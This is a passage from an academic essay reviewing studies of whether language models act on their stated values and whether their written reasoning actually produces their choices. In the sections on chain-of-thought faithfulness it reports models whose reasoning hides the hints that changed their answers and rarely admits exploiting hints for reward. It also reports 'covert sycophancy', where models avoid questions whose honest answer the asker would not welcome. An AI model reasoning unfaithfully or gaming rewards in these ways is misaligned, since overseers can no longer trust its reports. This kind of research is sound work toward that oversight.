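The weights on successor features are the most natural candidates for attitudes to properties, but treating them this way assumes that the features are the right ones. Suppose we describe the autopilot's courses by "progress plus calm" and "calm", instead of by "progress" and "calm". The offshore course then has features of (4, 1) and the coastal course (5, 4). With weights of (2, −1), their values are 8 − 1 = 7 and 10 − 4 = 6, the same as with weights of (2, 1) on the original features. The same autopilot now seems to count calm against a course. When engineers choose the features, they have some reason to favour one description. When the system learns its features, as behavioural foundation models often do, we may not be able to work out from its choices which description to use. Barreto and colleagues also point out that the reward itself could be one of the features. We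 could then learn nothing from its weight about which properties of a course matter.

An actor's scores fit the dispositional reading of preference best, since they directly determine how likely each action is. An actor-critic agent that goes offshore 73% of the time against its critic's estimate is weak-willed only if that estimate is the agent's own verdict. If the engineers removed the critic after training, the critic helped shape the deployed agent but is not part of it, so the agent has no such verdict to act against.

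A language model's stated evaluation has the form of a judgement, because it is a sentence that calls one thing better than another. To treat it as the model's overall judgement, we would have to assume that the model gives much the same verdict when someone rewords the question, and that the verdict reflects more than the kind of answer that training rewarded. To treat it as a preference in the sense of Bradley's draft, we would also need the model to be disposed to choose accordingly. The purchasing assistant does not meet this last condition, because it praises the yawl but usually buys the cutter.

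## Do language models choose what they say they value?

Researchers compare a language model's *stated preferences*, its answers when asked what it values, with its *revealed preferences*, which they infer from its choices. They do this to find out whether real models behave like the purchasing assistant that praises the yawl and buys the cutter.

### What counts as a choice

"Choice" covers three different things in these studies. Sometimes the model gives a verdict on a described case, such as whether a self-driving car should swerve. Sometimes it makes a hypothetical choice, where the prompt tells it to imagine being, for example, an AI system monitoring a clinical trial, and asks what it would do. And sometimes its choice has consequences, because it picks which of two tasks it then has to perform.

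Researchers disagree about which of a model's answers count as statements and which count as choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two described states of the world they would prefer, and classed the answers as stated preferences. Other researchers class answers to equally imaginary dilemmas as revealed preferences. Much of the evidence for a gap between what models say and what they choose therefore compares one kind of statement with another.

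### General principles and particular cases

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and then gave them concrete cases. They estimated how often a model favoured a principle in general and how often it followed the same principle in the cases. These two probabilities differed by an average of 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions on average, so they left it out of the comparison.

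A difference of this size does not necessarily mean that a model switched principles, since a fall from 95% to 58% would still leave it favouring the same one. Some of the cases also do not test the intended principle. GPT answered that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and that a car should swerve into one pedestrian to save five, but not into two. Gu and colleagues count the refusal to hit two people as a deviation, although the general question only mentioned sacrificing one.

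In another case, the general question was whether *people* put looks before money when choosing partners. The prompt then told GPT that it was Peter, or in another version Kate, and asked which of two people it liked. GPT chose the better-looking candidate as Peter and the richer one as Kate. This may well reflect a stereotype, but neither question was about the model's own values.

In a fairer test, the model said whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, and then filled in "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer. One "she" for a nurse proves little, because the model had to write one or the other. But if a model said that language models should avoid these stereotypes and then always wrote "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers, its choices would contradict its stated view.

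Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, worked on a larger scale, with 56 values such as equality, loyalty and social power. They placed each value in 132 settings by combining 12 countries with 11 topics such as work and religion. In one task, a model rated its agreement with the value in that setting. In a separate task, it chose between two actions written in the first person, one expressing the value and one rejecting it.

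Their "alignment rate" averaged 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, the best model, and 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo, the worst. This sounds as if even the best model acted on its stated values only about half the time. But the rate is an F1 score, which in this case is

2 × (both answers reject the value) / [2 × (both answers reject the value) + (answers conflict)].

The score leaves out every case in which the model endorsed a value and then chose the action that expressed it. Suppose a model's two answers both favour the value in 75 of 100 cases, both reject it in 10 and conflict in 15. The answers agree in 85% of cases, but the score is 20/35, or 0.57.

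In Shen and colleagues' results, all seven models gave conflicting answers in between 14% and 19% of cases. A model that favoured the value 75% of the time in each task, with no connection between the two, would do so in 37.5% of cases. The F1 score is useful because a model that agreed with everything would never conflict with itself, and we would learn nothing from its consistency. But their phrase "substantial misalignment" describes the rarer cases in which a model rejects a value better than it describes the model's answers as a whole.

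The direction of the conflicts also differed between the models. In 1,385 of its 1,421 conflicts, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. In 903 of its 1,106, Claude Sonnet 4 endorsed the value but chose the other action.

One of these conflicts concerned loyalty in a religious setting in the United States. The model endorsed loyalty, but it chose to criticise members of its religious group publicly when it disagreed with them, instead of always supporting them. In Thoma's terms, loyalty is a property, and each action is a prospect with other properties. Public criticism may be disloyal but honest. A model can count loyalty in an action's favour and still choose the disloyal action, just as the boat buyer can like mahogany and turn down a leaky mahogany boat.

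### How one set of values can produce two rankings

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared two rankings of 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and care, for each of 24 models. For the stated ranking, they asked the model which of two values should take priority, without giving any context. For the revealed ranking, they had the model choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas from an existing collection. Another language model had already labelled the values that supported each action. Each choice counted as a win for every value behind the chosen action and a loss for every value behind the other.

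This scoring can make a coherent agent look inconsistent. Suppose an agent gives truthfulness a weight of 5, care a weight of 4 and protection a weight of 3, and adds up the weights on each side of a dilemma. If we ask it to compare the values in pairs, it ranks truthfulness first, care second and protection third. Now suppose it faces many dilemmas in which a lie would serve both care and protection, and a few in which care conflicts with protection. It lies in all of the first kind, because 4 + 3 is more than 5, and sides with care in the rest. Truthfulness loses every dilemma it appears in, so the revealed ranking is care, protection, truthfulness. Although the agent used the same weights throughout, the correlation between the two rankings is −0.5, on a scale from 1 (identical) to −1 (opposite).

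Nobody knows how much of the measured gap arises this way. Researchers could check by estimating a weight for each value from all the dilemmas together, which would separate the effect of truthfulness from the effects of the values opposing it. If values interact, as they can in Dietrich and List's model, researchers would also need to estimate weights for combinations of values.

### Letting models decline to choose

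Mahajan and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when models may also answer "equal" or "it depends". They dropped these neutral answers before building the rankings, and left out models that were neutral more than 99% of the time. For 16 of the models, they also tested whether stated and revealed rankings correlated more strongly in more capable models.

| Stated comparisons | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings | Its relation to capability |
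|---|---|---|---|
| Must pick a side | Must pick a side | Varies widely between models | −0.20 |
| May be neutral | Must pick a side | Higher for most models | 0.58 |
| May be neutral | May be neutral | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

For the largest Llama 3.1 model, allowing neutral answers to the stated comparisons raised the correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of these comparisons. If a model has no settled view about privacy and justice, forcing it to rank them adds noise to the stated ranking, which a neutral answer avoids. In the dilemmas, though, many models were neutral so often that too few decisive choices remained to support a ranking. The low correlations in the bottom row are therefore poor evidence that models choose against their values.

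Whether capable models seem more consistent than weak ones also depends on the protocol. The relation between capability and consistency is statistically significant under only one of the three protocols, the one in the middle row.

Neutral answers are hard to interpret too. Mahajan and colleagues take them as a sign of weak or indeterminate preferences. Thoma would describe someone whose reasons don't settle a matter in the same way. But Gu and colleagues suspect that Claude gave neutral answers because it was trained to avoid committing itself, since it took sides in concrete cases. A model trained this way could give neutral answers about two values but favour the same one whenever it has to act.

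Mahajan and colleagues also tried to bring each model's choices closer to its stated values by putting its ranking of those values into its instructions and telling it to follow that ranking in the dilemmas. A few models became more consistent, but many became less so, and the Claude models consistently got worse. The researchers cite earlier work in which a similar method improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

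The instructions told the model to find the highest-ranked value on each side and choose the action that the higher of the two supported. Our agent with weights of 5, 4 and 3 would have to stop lying under this rule, although its stated ranking did not imply that truthfulness outweighs care and protection *together*. So the experiment tested whether models can follow a strict order of priority, which is a stronger commitment than the ranking they had stated.

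### Are a model's choices consistent with one another?

If a model's choices do not fit together, there is no single revealed preference for its statements to match. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with 23 models and 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented the outcomes in pairs, in both orders, and fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

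P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ turns a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0.4 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the better one about 73% of the time.

The fit improved with model size. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% expected from random choices. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities predict answers in another format, though the choices in both formats are hypothetical.

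A model's stated principles can also conflict with its pattern of choices. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet it may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly. A model that values loyalty may still act disloyally because it values honesty more. Competing values can't explain GPT-4o's conflict as easily, because trading lives at ten to one is inconsistent with counting them equally.

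But the rate may exaggerate the model's bias. Mazeika and colleagues derived it from curves of the form a × ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives, a is how strongly the model responds to numbers, and b depends on the country. Suppose a is 0.2 for both countries and the variances of the two outcomes add up to 1. Then a gap of 0.46 in b is enough to produce a rate of ten to one, because 0.2 × ln(10) = 0.46. With equal numbers of lives, such a model would save the Japanese group only 68% of the time. The rate would be extreme mostly because the model hardly responds to how many people it saves.

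Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is too easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that a better test is whether the choices extend to new cases. Using an idea from Hare, they argue that an agent that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' set and wrote seven versions of each, changing in small steps only the property that made it attractive or unattractive. After checks, they kept 100 of these "ladders" and compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each.

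When models compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But when they compared each version with an unrelated statement, the rate at which they picked the version rose or stayed level all the way up the ladder in only 59.5% of cases. In the other cases, the model at some point picked a better version less often than a worse one, which contradicted its own direct comparison of the two.

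The test is strict because a single changed answer in 20 trials can produce a dip. In most cases the win rates were close to a curve without reversals, which suggests that many of the failures were small. But a model can also pass by ignoring the improvements altogether, because its curve is then flat and never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score (80.1% with reasoning switched on) and also had notably flat curves. A high score can therefore reflect a weak response to the improvements rather than well-ordered values.

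Ajavi and colleagues found no clear benefit from model size. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3%, below the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini at 54.1%. Reasoning before answering raised the score of the smallest version, GPT-5.4 Nano, from 25.3% to 58.2%, although one model from another family scored lower with reasoning. Consistency also depended on the subject. Models with reasoning averaged 89% on life and species but 39% on personal freedom. Ajavi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models reproduce disagreements in their training data, which is plausible for religion and freedom.

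Numerical answers have a similar problem. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied models' estimates of what a particular person would pay for things. If she would pay 30 dollars for one item and 20 for another, she should be indifferent between keeping the first and swapping it for the second plus 10 dollars. The models' estimates departed from this pattern enough that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. These estimates concern someone else's preferences, so they do not show that a model's own are incoherent. But the result resembles Tversky and colleagues' finding that people weigh the same attributes differently depending on the form of the question.

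### When the model has to do what it picks

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that in most earlier studies, models never faced the results of their choices. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, which was either tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, or creative, like writing metaphors. In another, they chose which of two questions to answer, and in a third, which of two pieces of professional work to start on.

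Among tasks with the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. They also preferred questions that led to the sort of mostly contemplative text they write when told to write anything they like. These findings support each other because neither came from asking the models what they enjoy.

In the experiment with questions, Wang and colleagues also estimated how much each feature of a question mattered with 14 other features held constant. This comes close to measuring an attitude to a property from choices between whole prospects. The largest effects included an aversion to obscene questions and to questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. They estimated that a question of the unwelcome kind would be chosen only about 14% of the time over an otherwise identical question at the reference level for this feature. The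 estimates depend on labels supplied by language models, and the labels differed moderately between models.

Wang and colleagues call this aversion "covert sycophancy" and say that a helpful and honest model would not have it. However, the model had to leave one question unanswered either way, and choosing the easier conversation is not lying. A doctor can value honesty and still prefer to start with the patient who will get good news. The result would conflict with a model's stated values only if the model had said that it does not avoid such questions, and Wang and colleagues did not ask it whether it does.

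Requiring the model to do the task it chooses is an improvement, because the choice then determines what it does next. But the task may not matter to the model in the way that a payment matters to a person in an economics experiment. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose, which avoids the question. They did not offer the same pairs of tasks as hypothetical choices, so we can't tell whether having to do the work changed what the models picked.

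In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) instead tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving people of various nationalities or adopting various policies. Rankings fitted to some of these choices predicted 94% of the rest. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. The prompts came in pairs, one with an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other with an outcome from the bottom third.

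Judges who could not see the promised outcomes preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the model to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse than promising nothing, so the sponsor's promises did affect the work.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent rankings do not show that the ranked outcomes motivate a model. This seems right for effort on writing tasks, but a preference does not have to affect effort. A conscientious translator may care which charity wins and still do equally good work for each. The models also never chose between the two outcomes by doing one thing rather than another. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences did match their donation advice and their pattern of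 refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. So a ranking may predict what a model picks or recommends without predicting how well the model performs a task.

### Separating inconsistency from context and format

Suppose a model endorses privacy over justice in the abstract but sides with justice in a dilemma. Its attitudes may be incoherent, it may have responded to something else in the dilemma, or it may have had no view and picked a side because the prompt required one.

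Reversing the order of the options is the simplest check on the format. In the experiment with questions, at least six of Wang and colleagues' 20 models had a strong bias towards one position. Excluding those models weakened the tendency for capable models to have fewer cycles, and in the experiment with professional work the tendency was no longer statistically significant. Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all the models included, because a model with cyclical choices is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for predicting a model's behaviour, but a habit of picking the first option isn't an attitude to either task, so it isn't evidence of whether the model's attitudes conflict.

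To interpret a neutral answer, researchers could ask the model to choose between the same two options again, this time without a neutral option. If it picks the same one in both orders and under several wordings, it has a stable disposition to choose that option, which it withheld when it could answer neutrally. If its pick changes with the order, researchers could slightly improve one option, as with the discount on one of the boats, to tell whether the model values the two equally or has no settled ranking.

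Researchers need to account for random mistakes separately. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to fit one utility function to fifteen choice tests and compare it with the preferences a model shows in strategic games. The method treats a model as more likely to choose options with higher utility, and adds a term for a fixed share of lapses, in which the model answers at random. If 10% of answers to two-option questions are lapses, a model that always prefers A will still pick B 5% of the time. Without such a term, researchers might mistake those answers for a weak preference or a contradiction.

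Context is harder to separate from incoherence, because whether a model is inconsistent depends on what it treats as relevant. The number of people a car would hit is a more obvious reason to change an answer than the name of the person whose part the model is playing. Researchers can change one feature at a time, as Gu and colleagues did with Peter and Kate, but they also have to ask the model whether that feature should matter. If the model says it should not, but changing the feature still changes the model's choice, appealing to context no longer removes the conflict.

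None of these checks compares an overall judgement with a choice between the same prospects, which a test of the purchasing assistant would have to do. Wang and colleagues' tasks would suit such a test, since a model could judge which of two tasks it would rather do and then, in a separate session, pick one and do it. They mention concurrent work by Yamin and colleagues (2026) that directly compares models' stated and revealed preferences and finds only moderate coherence. If a model repeatedly judged one option better but took the other, with the same information and in both orders, its other values or the format would be unlikely to explain the mismatch.

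## Does a model's stated reasoning produce its choice?

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. The purchasing assistant might compare the yawl and the cutter in writing, conclude that the yawl is better, and then place an order. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines *faithfulness* as how closely the written steps match the reasoning the model actually uses.

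We can ask whether the assistant buys the boat it has just judged better, whether it would buy a different boat if someone changed its written reasoning, and whether it can report how much price and lifespan weighed in its choice. These questions can have different answers. If the assistant settled on the yawl before writing anything and then wrote an argument for it, its purchase would match its verdict even though the argument did not influence the purchase.

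### Does the action match the written verdict?

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied models that seem to work out the better action and then take another. The model sees several buttons, each of which pays random rewards around an average that the model does not know, and it has 50 presses to earn as much as it can. It has to balance pressing the button that has paid best so far against trying the others. The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, to use a standard method that gives each button a score. In the version the model wrote down,

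score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is how many of them were on that button. A button that has paid 0.9 on average over 7 of 11 presses scores about 0.9 + 0.83 = 1.73. A button that the model has never pressed has an infinite score, so the method tries every button early on.

The button with the highest score in the model's working was the right one 87% of the time. Even then, the model pressed the best button in only 21% of cases. In 58%, it pressed the button with the highest score among those it had already tried, passing over an untried one. (Elsewhere the paper gives 89% instead of 87%, and 64% instead of 58%.)

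In the one response that Schmied and colleagues print, the model acted on its verdict, so the response does not show weakness of will. The model gave the untried buttons infinite scores and the green button 1.47, then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed it. Its verdict contradicted its scores, much as the boat buyer's verdict for the ketch contradicted her attitudes. The researchers compared the model's scores with its actions, so their rates do not show how often it pressed a button other than the one it had just named.

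Schmied and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train two smaller Gemma models, rewarding them for the results of the actions they took after writing out their reasoning. Both models then earned more, and the smaller one tried about 12 percentage points more of the buttons. Schmied and colleagues conclude that this training narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but they measured the gap only in the 27B model, which they did not train this way. When they made the 27B model start by trying every button, it did almost as well as the standard method, so its main difficulty seems to have been exploring rather than acting on what it knew about the buttons.

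*PaperGuide* (2026) describes a similar test with three options and two models of about 7 billion parameters. When their reasoning was correct, the models acted on it 41.6% and 50.3% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. But their reasoning was correct in fewer than 17% of steps, so the test mostly shows that these models could not do the task.

Yufeng Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, separately measured how often language models act against their stated decisions. The models played Texas Hold'em poker and wrote each decision on a labelled line before acting. The action contradicted this line in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Wang instead used a simple program to find the decision in the models' ordinary prose, the apparent rate was 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. The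 program often wrongly counted an option mentioned in passing as the model's conclusion.

The step from reasoning to decision was less reliable. In a further test, Haiku estimated its chance of winning and the *pot odds* (the lowest chance of winning that would justify paying to stay in), wrote out a rule for comparing the two, and stated a decision. In one hand it estimated a 0.42 chance of winning and pot odds of 0.167. Its rule was to raise the bet if its chance of winning exceeded the pot odds by more than 0.05, but it decided only to match the current bet, because its hand was, it said, weak against several opponents.

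Misapplied rules of this sort accounted for 33.4% of the mistakes that Wang could classify in Haiku's play, but 8.4% in DeepSeek-Reasoner's. Haiku chose a more cautious action than the rule required in 99.5% of its misapplications. When Haiku was told to apply the rule mechanically, misapplications fell from 13.9% of its decisions to 6.8%.

If we treat Haiku's written decisions as its preferences, it almost always obeyed the Choice Principle, even when its decision did not follow from its own numbers. These decisions may not have misrepresented anything Haiku cared about, because the rule linking those numbers to a decision came from Wang's prompt. Having a weak hand against several opponents may also be a good reason for caution that the rule omits.

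Reasoning before acting may help a model act on judgements it can already make. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares models' judgements about whether a task needs an external tool with whether they use one. On tasks that all needed a tool, one version of Qwen3-235B often judged correctly but didn't use one. This was more common than the opposite mismatch, judging wrongly but using a tool, by 42.58 percentage points. For the version that reasons first, the difference was only 1.96 points, although it could also be small if both kinds of mismatch were common.

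*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) looked for the judgement in a model's internal activity instead of its words, and found that most errors arose in the step from this internal signal to the action. But information researchers can extract from a model may not be a verdict the model has reached, just as a critic's forecast of reward may not be a judgement that the outcome is good.

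### Does changing the reasoning change the action?

A model's verdicts could match its actions perfectly without producing them. An *intervention test* changes the reasoning to see whether the action changes too. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a version in which researchers replace one step of a model's reasoning with a contradictory one, let the model continue from there, and compare the new answer with the old one. We could replace "The yawl will last longer" with "The cutter will last longer" in the purchasing assistant's reasoning and see which boat it buys.

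If the assistant still buys the yawl, it may have ignored its reasoning, noticed that the new sentence was false, or preferred the yawl for its price as well. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes early tests by Lanham and colleagues in which models could still reach correct answers after researchers cut their reasoning short or added errors to it. A model could do this by ignoring its reasoning or by correcting the errors. If the assistant switches to the cutter, we learn that such a sentence *can* change its purchase, but not that the original sentence led it to the yawl.

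Researchers can also change the question and check whether the reasoning mentions the change. Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that the user favours a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often to gain reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

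Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so Chen and colleagues' low rates do not hold for all reasoning models. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which includes 16 leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, also finds that training matters more than size.

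The exact rates depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it, but final answers are usually shorter and leave out many things, which could also explain the gap.

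These tests show that a model's reasoning can omit something that affected its answer, but not that the reasoning had no effect. Suppose a broker's website labels the cutter "editor's choice", and the assistant writes three paragraphs about the cutter's speed before buying it. The label may have led the assistant to write about speed, and the paragraphs may then have led it to buy the cutter. The reasoning would be a misleading account of the choice but still part of its cause.

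Models can also rationalise when nobody has planted a hint. If a model answered yes to both "Is the yawl longer than the cutter?" and "Is the cutter longer than the yawl?", with a different argument each time, a tendency to say yes would explain its answers better than either argument. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* treats this pattern as a sign of unfaithfulness. It finds that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

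### When the reasoning comes from another situation

Recent experiments with agents have found that written reasoning can strongly affect what a model does. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move through a grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They then gave the model a description of one position, followed by the beginning of the reasoning it had written in another position, where it had made a different move. On average, the model gave the move that matched the transplanted reasoning a probability of between 0.60 and 0.67, and the move it had originally made in the position shown between 0.13 and 0.17.

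In another test, the researchers added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched to that move when its eventual move had a probability below 0.7 at that point, and switched in 62.5% of cases when the probability was 0.95 or more. Neutral sentences changed its preferred move only 9.6% of the time. But telling the model which move is correct is close to giving it an instruction, so switching may show only that the model does what it reads. The transplanted reasoning is better evidence because the model had written it while choosing a move.

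Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 99.87% of cases, its preference settled before it announced a move in words, by a median of 523 tokens. So the announcement usually came too late to have produced the choice.

The earlier reasoning may still have produced the choice. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.35, and its preferred move changed six times on average. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a similar finding from another study, in which reasoning steps stopped influencing the answer 70–85% of the way through the chain.

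If a model can do a task without reasoning, its reasoning has less chance to affect its choice. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes tests in which an agent had to decide which file to move, using a history that showed whether a file was locked. In one version, the lock changed after the history first mentioned it, so the agent had to work out its current state. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to rely on the outdated information. In 17 pairs of histories it moved the file that was now locked, and in 4 it moved the unlocked one. But when researchers supplied reasoning from the opposite history, the model's move depended strongly on that reasoning. This is some evidence that written reasoning affects a model's choice when the task requires it.

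But when the researchers changed only the explicit statements about the lock in the model's reasoning, its move changed in just one pair. The model seems to have followed the conclusion and plan in the reasoning without checking them against each stated fact. Replacing a single sentence, as in our test of the purchasing assistant, could therefore miss the effect of the reasoning as a whole.

How often models write reasoning that plays no part in their answers probably depends on more than the difficulty of the task. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cites earlier evidence that difficulty has an effect, but finds that model family has a stronger one.

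### Can a model report its own weights?

Even if the assistant's reasoning affects its purchases, it may not be able to say how it trades price against lifespan. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new attitudes to the attributes of options. The researchers invented 100 choosers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 on five attributes, which for the flat included floor area and ceiling height. A program chose between pairs of options by adding up each option's weighted attributes, and the researchers trained the models on 50 of each chooser's choices. The training examples did not include the weights.

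The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each chooser, and used these to estimate the weights the models had learned. The estimates correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the assigned weights, so the training had largely worked. In separate sessions, without seeing any of their choices, the models reported how heavily they would weigh each attribute. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the choosers and tested them on the other half.

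| Correlation between reported and estimated weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, before learning the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports show that common sense does not explain the result. A random number generator decided that Macbeth wants low ceilings, so nobody could guess it. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation anyone has found between people's reported and actual weights is about 0.80.

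But a model could reach a correlation of 0.54 without knowing how much each attribute matters, by reporting only whether it counts for or against an option. If the true weights are spread evenly from −100 to 100, getting the direction right 81% of the time would give a correlation of about 0.54, and getting it right 93% of the time would give about 0.74. So the correlations are good evidence that the models could report their attitudes to properties, but weaker evidence that they could report the rates of exchange that settle trade-offs. However, the researchers estimated each chooser's weights from only 50 choices, and errors in those estimates would make the models' reports look less accurate than they were.

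Plunkett and colleagues also tested 100 choosers whose preferences the models had not learned in training, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. Training on reports raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The weights here were not random, so common sense could explain part of the match. For example, a model could use the assumption that Valjean would want cheap cereal both to choose for him and to describe his priorities. Still, the correlation rose even though the training on reports did not include these choosers.

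The experiment comes closer than most to comparing attitudes to properties with explicit reports of those attitudes, but the attitudes belong to characters that the models are imitating. Plunkett and colleagues also did not test whether the models were *introspecting*, meaning that their reports came from the process that produces their choices. Training on Macbeth's choices might have taught the models to choose as Macbeth does and, separately, to describe him correctly. The experiment covered only choices between options with a few numerical attributes, so it does not show that a model could report a habit of picking the first option or an aversion to unwelcome questions.

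### Cause, accompaniment and rationalisation

Suppose the purchasing assistant writes that the yawl is better and then buys it. Its verdict *causes* the purchase if the assistant would have bought something else after writing a different verdict. The verdict *accompanies* the purchase if both come from an earlier state and writing the verdict does not affect the purchase. The assistant *rationalises* if it writes an argument for a choice it made for other reasons.

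We would expect the purchase to match the verdict in all three cases, so a match does not distinguish them. A mismatch is more informative, because it shows that writing the verdict was not enough to determine the purchase. Asking the assistant for its weights in a separate session does not distinguish the cases either. Because Plunkett and colleagues assigned the weights at random, they could show that the same training shaped both the models' choices and their reports. But the choices and reports could not have influenced each other during the test.

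Replacing the stated reasoning does test whether it causes the choice, but what we learn depends on how much we replace. If we change only the final verdict, we may find that the assistant had settled on the yawl several paragraphs earlier. Replacing all the reasoning may show that it matters as a whole, but not which part matters. Hints can reveal rationalisation, but the "editor's choice" label shows that an argument can help cause a choice even when it leaves out the real reason for that choice.

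We could avoid artificial sentences by having the assistant reason about the same two boats many times. If it sometimes concluded in favour of the yawl and sometimes the cutter, we could stop each piece of reasoning at various points and let the assistant finish it several times. Suppose the purchases hardly differed between pieces of reasoning stopped before a certain paragraph, but matched what the assistant concluded in that paragraph when we stopped after it. That would be good evidence that the assistant made up its mind while writing the paragraph. If it mostly bought the same boat however the reasoning began, it had probably favoured that boat from the start.
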